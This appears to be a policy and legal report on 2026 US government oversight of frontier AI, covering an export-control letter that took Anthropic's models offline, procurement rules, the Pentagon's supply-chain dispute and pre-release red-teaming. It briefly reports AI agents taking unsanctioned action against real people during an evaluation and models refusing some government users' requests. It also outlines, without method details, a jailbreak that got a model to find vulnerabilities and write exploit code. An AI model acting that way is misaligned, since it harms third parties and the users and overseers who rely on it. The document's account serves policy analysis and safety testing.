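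STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) points out that the guidance is for prosecutors and is not a new criminal statute. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance program when deciding how to handle alleged misconduct. If they were investigating a brokerage whose AI agent had made fraudulent trades, they might now also ask whether anyone independent had tested the agent. This gives companies a modest legal reason to allow outside testing, but a developer that refused would face no penalty for the refusal itself.

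### Is this licensing in practice?

Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the government now determines the standards that models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them to the public. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and argues that a program developers join under that threat is voluntary "in name only". He also calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer.

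The legal part of this argument is overstated, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under powers that the disclaimer does not affect. There is no sign that the law required OpenAI to get a license before opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

Conner's practical argument is stronger. OpenAI dropped its planned launch when the government asked, two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models from the market. The timing does not prove that fear of export controls persuaded OpenAI, which may also have shared the government's security concerns. Michael's October remarks partly support Conner, because a senior official was openly presenting export controls as a way to deal with uncooperative companies. But the company in Michael's example had refused to act on a problem the government had already found, so it is less clear that the government would punish a developer merely for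 declining a review.

The clearest evidence would come from a developer that declined a review and released a highly capable model anyway, but there seems to be no public example. Curi's sources named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but other developers may have taken part without publicity, or their models may have fallen below the threshold.

Conner also worries about secrecy. Without public rules, he writes, the administration could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened. A well-designed licensing law would reduce the risk with published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. A developer that receives an informal request has none of these protections and would find the request hard to challenge in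 court, because it has no legal consequences and judges generally review agency decisions that do.

Supporters of the voluntary approach see its informality as an advantage. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to build a regulatory scheme on "a static set of knowledge", which could have unintended consequences. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the September commitment a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than two weeks, while a regulation usually takes months or years to write. Early access also gives defenders time to fix their software, whatever the government's tests show. Most of these benefits would remain if the administration published its procedure and kept only the benchmark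 secret.

The two sides are closer on whether the government should ever be able to stop a model. Conner accepts that it may sometimes need to, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

He also wants hearings on the framework, which are now more likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their committees could subpoena the framework from January, although the administration might fight the subpoena in court.

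## The June 2026 export-control letter that took two models offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off both models worldwide.

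### From a security report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government learned of the report and contacted Anthropic. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A White House official said that export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic complained that officials had described the problem only verbally. Both accounts could be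 true, since a few hours of phone calls would leave little time to share written evidence.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

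The law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. An Indian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have kept her out, because she would connect from a US address. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem.

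Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted a complete shutdown and knew that the order would cause one. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. But an export control was an unreliable way to force a shutdown, because if Anthropic had already been checking its customers' passports, it could have kept serving US citizens in the United States, including any criminals among them.

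### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

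This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked, although Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether it knew of something worse.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could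 release a new model.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which remained unavailable to all customers for the next few days.

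Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It also said it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and would supply staff and computing power for the testing. Lutnick's first letter started the negotiations that produced this promise of testing before release, though the letter itself had not asked for any test. No statute punishes Anthropic for breaking the promise, but Commerce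 could send another letter.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under the Act, as printed in the US Code (2021), exporting includes sending an item out of the country in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as an export to China.

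Commerce uses an is-informed letter to notify one company that it needs a license for a particular item or transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and public restrictions have often followed. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world.

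Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the US Code concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which seems to describe the Anthropic letter. But the power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. There is no public sign that Fable or Mythos went through that process.

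The other provision, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. It covers China, Russia, Venezuela, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and some other countries under strict US controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for that concern in the models' reported hacking abilities. Officials also worried that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

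Commerce could defend the worldwide scope by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore. That would justify checks outside the listed countries, but it would less clearly justify requiring a license for every Canadian hospital. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

The penalties made it risky to disobey the letter first and contest it later. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are far heavier than those for refusing to answer a Defense Production Act survey. Commerce can also impose civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If each foreign user counted as a separate violation, a company with 10,000 of them could in theory face $3 billion in fines.

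### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model runs on a server and only the answer travels to Toronto. The letter's legality depends largely on whether this counts as exporting the model or as releasing its technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

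The weights are the easiest case because giving them to a foreign person hands over the model itself, which is probably an export of technology. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

Access is much harder to fit into the law. The bureau issued opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the 2014 opinion, it considered customers who used software on a provider's servers without downloading it, and concluded that "there is no export of software", according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A customer who sends prompts to Fable is in much the same position. But these opinions are tied to their facts, and the bureau never meant them to settle every question about the cloud.

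The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If a developer can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable by collecting enough answers, Commerce can argue that access gradually releases the technology.

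Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distilling a model from its answers to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of effort, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one. The bureau also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

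The comparison is limited because the exclusion covers only foreign persons inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export of software. The comparison therefore applies better to the foreign engineer in Seattle than to the user in Toronto, for whom the cloud opinions matter more.

Distillation also has little to do with the reported reason for the letter, which was officials' worry that users could get help with cyberattacks. Copying a model through distillation requires a massive number of questions, so a limit on bulk use would have dealt with it while leaving most foreign customers online.

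A theory based on outputs fits the cyber concern better. The Act's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a hacking tool already under export control, the answer itself might be controlled technology. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models as a whole and did not identify any such tool. A narrower letter covering instructions for listed tools would have been easier to defend. Anthropic could have tried to comply with it by adjusting its filters, and most users might not have noticed.

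In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau the missing power to regulate foreign access to controlled items over the internet. In March the bill was still in a Senate committee. Courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that have not passed, but this one shows that many legislators thought the existing law was inadequate.

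An older case gives the government some support. Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States* summarizes a challenge to rules that treated posting technical data on the public internet as an export. The plaintiffs, who wanted to publish files for making guns, failed to get a preliminary injunction because the judge thought they were unlikely to win. But that case involved a different statute, and anyone who visited the website could have downloaded the files, whereas Fable's users cannot download the model.

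Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations didn't cover the models because they had already been published, or that their answers were protected "informational materials", such as books and films. The second protection is a limit on the president's emergency economic powers. The Export Control Reform Act expressly adopts the limits in that emergency law, with some exceptions, though Harvard Law Review treats export controls as lacking this one. Neither argument has been tested for a model that writes new text on request.

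Overall, the letter had a reasonable legal basis for controlling the weights and a weak one for controlling ordinary use.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, was the first company to sue. It was an Anthropic customer and had built its legal platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and block its enforcement. It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers laws and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

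The last claim would have been hard to win, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick clearly exceeded his statutory power or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As a result, no court decided whether access to a model is an export. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, but it does not appear to have sued over the letter. A developer in its position has good reason to negotiate, because it loses revenue every day its models are offline and will need the same officials' cooperation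 for its next release.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the identification process in section 4817. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26, but the department does not appear to have published any.

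Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed at a House hearing in July that there had been no review by other departments. He said none was required, because is-informed letters do not need the approvals that license applications do, according to S&P Global (2026). His reasoning may well be right for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not address section 4817, which applies only to technology that has been through a process involving several departments.

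Kessler was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear which finding justified taking the model off the market, though CAISI may have been more worried in the first few hours than after two weeks of tests.

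Kessler also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the supposedly voluntary pathway in Trump's June order. His remark supports Conner's argument about implicit threats more directly than Emil Michael's October interview does, because Kessler linked the sanction to skipping the review. No developer is known to have tested whether the bureau would use those tools.

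### The case for an emergency power

An emergency power over models has a good justification. If a newly released model could help thousands of people attack hospitals or power grids, the government could not wait months for a regulation. A developer that earns money from the model may underestimate the danger. A shutdown can be reversed while the weights are still on the company's servers, but the damage from a successful attack may be permanent. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power shortly before the letter arrived. He proposed basing it on outside assessments and including protection against political favoritism.

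The June letter came with few of the protections that Amodei had in mind. Commerce had published no standard for how dangerous a jailbreak must be, so other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. Commerce also named no test that Fable had failed. Anthropic had no right to a hearing before it shut the models down. The Act guarantees a hearing before a civil penalty, so to get one the company would first have had to disobey and risk prosecution. Mistakes in using this power also harm security. When Anthropic withdrew the models, people who were using them to find and fix flaws lost access.

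The Atlantic Council article proposes that Commerce act only on a written finding by CAISI, under published criteria and with a right of appeal. For a widely used commercial model, the finding would have to show broad, ongoing harm and reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so the expiry date would have made no difference, but the written finding would have given Congress the government's evidence by June 14. Requiring ongoing harm seems too strict, because it could force officials to wait for the first attack before acting.

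Commerce could also use export law less drastically. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish a technical threshold and place models above it in a temporary control category, which would at least treat all developers alike. The Act also lets Commerce attach conditions to export licenses. In principle, the department could license foreign access to a model only if the developer completes a red-team test or admits an outside auditor. A president could order this without new legislation, but the condition would bind developers only if courts accepted that answering a foreign user's prompt is an export.

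## Conditions on federal purchasing

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An agency that buys an AI model can write conditions into the contract, and the developer has to accept them or lose the sale. A president could therefore tell agencies to buy frontier models only from developers that red-team them and submit to audits.

### From an order to a contract clause

The usual authority for such orders is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Its purpose is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services, and it lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used it to require contractors to check their employees' immigration status and provide paid sick leave.

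In 1979, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld an order by President Carter that kept large contracts from companies that exceeded his wage and price guidelines. The court asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, and found one because lower prices would save the government money. This test is lenient, but an order must also be consistent with other statutes. In 1996, the same court struck down President Clinton's order against hiring contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed companies to do so.

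A procurement order normally instructs the FAR Council, a small group of senior purchasing officials, to amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules. The council drafts a standard clause, takes public comments and tells agencies which contracts must contain it. If the president wants faster action, agencies can start using the clause before the council finishes. The order does not change any contract by itself. The clause binds a company once it signs a contract that contains it. If the company breaks the clause, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or, in serious cases, bar the company from future contracts.

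Procurement law encourages agencies to use ordinary commercial terms when they buy products sold to the public, such as chatbot subscriptions. But it makes an exception for clauses that carry out an executive order, so a president can add terms that a purchasing officer might not be able to add.

### The vaccine mandate

President Biden tested the limits of the Procurement Act in September 2021 with Executive Order 14042, which required federal contractors to follow COVID-19 guidance from a government task force. The guidance required contractors to have their employees vaccinated, with medical and religious exceptions. The White House budget director determined that the guidance would promote economy and efficiency, partly because vaccinated workers would miss fewer days of work. The FAR Council issued a model clause three weeks after the order, and agencies began adding it to contracts.

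In 2021, President Biden issued an executive order requiring federal contractors, which employ roughly a fifth of American workers, to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. Several groups of states sued, and in December 2021 a judge in Georgia blocked the mandate nationwide. Three appeals courts later ruled against it, though they narrowed some of the injunctions, and a fourth ruled for it.

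The Sixth Circuit read the Act as concerning the efficiency of the government's own purchasing system, not the general productivity of the companies that sell to it. If the Act did cover contractors' general productivity, a president could presumably order their employees to stop smoking, since healthier workers miss fewer days.

The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits relied more on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. They did not think general language about purchasing was clear enough to support a medical requirement for millions of people.

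The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023. It held that the doctrine does not limit the president, who is accountable to voters in a way that agencies are not. It also found a close enough link between vaccination and efficient contracting. Biden ended the mandate the next month, and the court later vacated its ruling because there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court never ruled on the contractor mandate.

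### The minimum-wage rulings

In April 2021 Biden had also used the Procurement Act to raise the minimum wage for many workers on federal contracts to $15 an hour, on the similar rationale that better-paid workers would be more productive and less likely to quit. The Tenth Circuit sided with the government in a case brought by river-rafting companies that operated on federal land. The Fifth Circuit also upheld the wage order, although it had blocked the vaccine mandate. A Ninth Circuit panel concluded that Biden had exceeded his authority, because the Act's statement of purpose does not grant any power. Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025.

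| Appeals court | Vaccine mandate | $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Against (2022) | For (2025) |
| Sixth Circuit | Against (2023) | No ruling |
| Ninth Circuit | For (2023, later vacated) | Against (2024) |
| Tenth Circuit | No ruling | For (2024) |
| Eleventh Circuit | Against (2022) | No ruling |

Two of these courts reached opposite conclusions on the wage order and the vaccine mandate, so it is hard to predict how any of them would treat an AI order. The wage order set what contractors pay for work on the contract, while the vaccine mandate governed employees' medical decisions, which also affected their lives outside work.

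A requirement to test an AI model is closer to the wage term than to the vaccine mandate, and in one respect it is easier to defend than the wage term, because it concerns the product the agency is buying. It should satisfy even the Sixth Circuit's narrow reading, since a model that leaks data or follows an attacker's instructions is a bad purchase. The order would be harder to defend if it covered every model a contractor makes, including those it never sells to the government, because it would then use contracts to regulate the company's wider business, as the vaccine mandate did.

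### The order on "woke AI"

Trump has already used procurement to influence how AI models behave. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to make compliance with these principles a term of the contract. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

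The budget office published its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance relies mostly on documents from vendors. At a minimum, agencies ask for the rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and limits, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. In some cases they can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but they should generally not demand the model's weights.

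A president could use the same structure to require safety tests. That requirement might be easier to enforce, because an agency can determine more objectively whether a developer tested its model for biological-weapons risks than whether an answer is politically neutral.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to remove a developer's restrictions on how its models could be used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department in January to allow "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models the department had used since 2024, gave up most of its restrictions but would not permit the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

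On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

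Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post the next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies quickly began to drop Claude.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explains that the formal designation rested on two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Section 3252 of the defense code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the public contracts code, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

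### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She found three independent grounds for doing so, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. In a four-page memo that served as the official justification, the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that due process entitled the company to notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it.

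The third ground was that Hegseth had exceeded his power under the statute and acted arbitrarily. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not change or switch off a model after delivering it, and the government dropped that argument. Michael had also told Anthropic's chief executive in an email about the contract, the day after the formal designation, "I think we are very close here".

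Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. However, Judge Lin ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out the directive, under a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. A presidential instruction to stop buying from a company therefore did not give the agencies that authority by itself.

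### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the statute by training it not to do certain tasks. The company's motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Katsas accepted that section 3252 is narrower and that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent.

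MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had refused some government users' requests. Lin gave little weight to one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also said the two disputed limits were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, whereas Katsas believed Anthropic could enforce its limits through training.

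The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could end all use of Claude instead of reviewing each use, and that a chance to object afterward was enough because the government needed to act quickly. It rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract term, not Anthropic's advocacy. According to the opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the department had done nothing against Anthropic during years of public advocacy and acted only when negotiations failed.

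Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority because it let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting the contract term. But Michael expressly counted the company's public statements against it in his memo. The government also told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, which makes it harder to argue that the term was the government's only concern.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should refer to something deceptive or subversive, as the words around it in the statute do. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

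On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Unless the ruling changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

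The decision creates a problem for any order that requires red-teaming. A developer might find during a test that its model helps users make nerve agents, and then train it to refuse. Under the majority's reading, officials who disliked that refusal could treat it as a supply-chain risk. A testing order should therefore tell agencies not to exclude a developer for adding safeguards in response to a test, at least not before trying to agree with the developer on a version for government use.

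### A clause requiring tests and an audit

The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for military use, according to the evidence before Lin. These tests show how the model handles realistic tasks, but they don't give the department the developer's own safety results or an auditor's view of its practices. A clause for all agencies could fill that gap:

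- **Test results.** Before an agency uses a frontier model or a major update to it, the developer provides the results of red-team tests on that version. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and evasion of human control.
- **Audit report.** The developer provides a report, less than a year old, from an auditor with no other business ties to it. The report states whether the developer ran the tests it describes and followed its published safety policy.
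- **Later discoveries.** If the developer discovers a serious new danger, it tells the agency within 72 hours.
- **Subcontractors.** A contractor that uses someone else's frontier model for the agency's work must obtain the same documents from the model's developer.
- **Remedies.** The agency does not accept a model without the documents. If the developer breaks the clause and does not correct the problem within 30 days, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model.

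A developer that lied in these documents might also face penalties for false certification.

The subcontractor term is important because agencies often get models through other companies. The Pentagon, for instance, has used Claude through partners' platforms. The existing clause on supply-chain exclusions also applies to all subcontractors, and contractors must check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

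Disputes would also arise over which uses that clause covers. It bans excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear whether this includes, say, accounting software with Claude built in. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. A testing clause could similarly lead cautious contractors to use only tested models throughout their business.

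The clause would cover the large US developers that sell to the government. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The clause would not cover developers with no federal customers, or models that a developer uses only internally or sells only to the public. Anthropic makes separate Claude Gov models for national security work, so testing them might reveal little about the safeguards on its public models.

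Open-weight models from abroad are even harder to regulate through purchasing conditions. Anyone can download one of the Chinese Kimi models and run it without a contract with its developer. The clause could keep such a model out of federal work if nobody supplied the documents, but it could not make the developer test the model or stop a private hospital from using it.

### How much money is at stake

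Direct federal sales appear to be a small part of Anthropic's revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it averaged at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company announced in February 2026, and about 0.2% of the $47 billion rate it reached in May. The Congressional Research Service found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's spending website, an $18,960 award from the State Department.

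These figures exclude sales through cloud companies and other contractors, so the true share is probably higher. For the other three developers, the best public figures available are the $200 million ceilings, which do not show how much the Pentagon spent.

The indirect effects can be much larger. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. But much of that pressure came from Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company, which Lin found unlawful. A lawful testing clause would put less money at risk. Most developers might still accept it, since they already run many of these tests, but one that objected could give up its federal contracts without losing much money. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

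## How a red-team test before release is carried out

A contract clause like this would require developers to hand over red-team results. The testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a well-documented example of how such results are produced. Before the release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model would attack outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI summarized the findings in its system card, the document describing a model's tests and safeguards, and AISI published its own account on September 28. OpenAI's and AISI's test results differ on whether Astra stays within its limits better than the previous model.

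### How testers get access

AISI tests models with the developers' permission, which they can refuse. It described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025 as voluntary collaborations. In August 2026, OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra, and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier experiments. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

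CAISI, the US testing body, also relies on agreements with developers. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated theirs, Tom's Hardware reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

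CAISI's current staff size and budget do not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell how many frontier models it could test at once. For comparison, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024.

The public also sees little of what CAISI finds. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new order, though testing continued internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In April, the White House had asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Britain's AISI still published a joint assessment with CAISI in July of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed US models at hacking.

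### The threat model

Testers first decide which harms to look for and who might cause them. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes two routes to serious cyber harm. A malicious user might direct the model to carry out an attack, or the model might carry one out on its own while pursuing a legitimate task. The company's worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

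OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. In its safeguards for the High level, the company assumes that a novice would need help with many steps, so one bad answer matters less. If a single answer were enough, a 98% refusal rate on dangerous requests would be much less reassuring.

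AISI designed its test for Astra around a narrower threat, to find out whether Astra would take sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Agents had done this during a routine evaluation at AISI, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. That incident was separate from the testing incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

### Choosing the version and the access

Outside testers usually work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before training or safety work is finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had an ordinary checkpoint, a "helpful-only" one that OpenAI prepared to answer requests the public model refuses, and two configurations with safeguards.

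Testers need a model's safeguards off to find out what it can do, because a refusal can hide an ability, but they need them on to find out whether the public is protected. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened, so the results describe the model's behavior and not the risk from the finished product.

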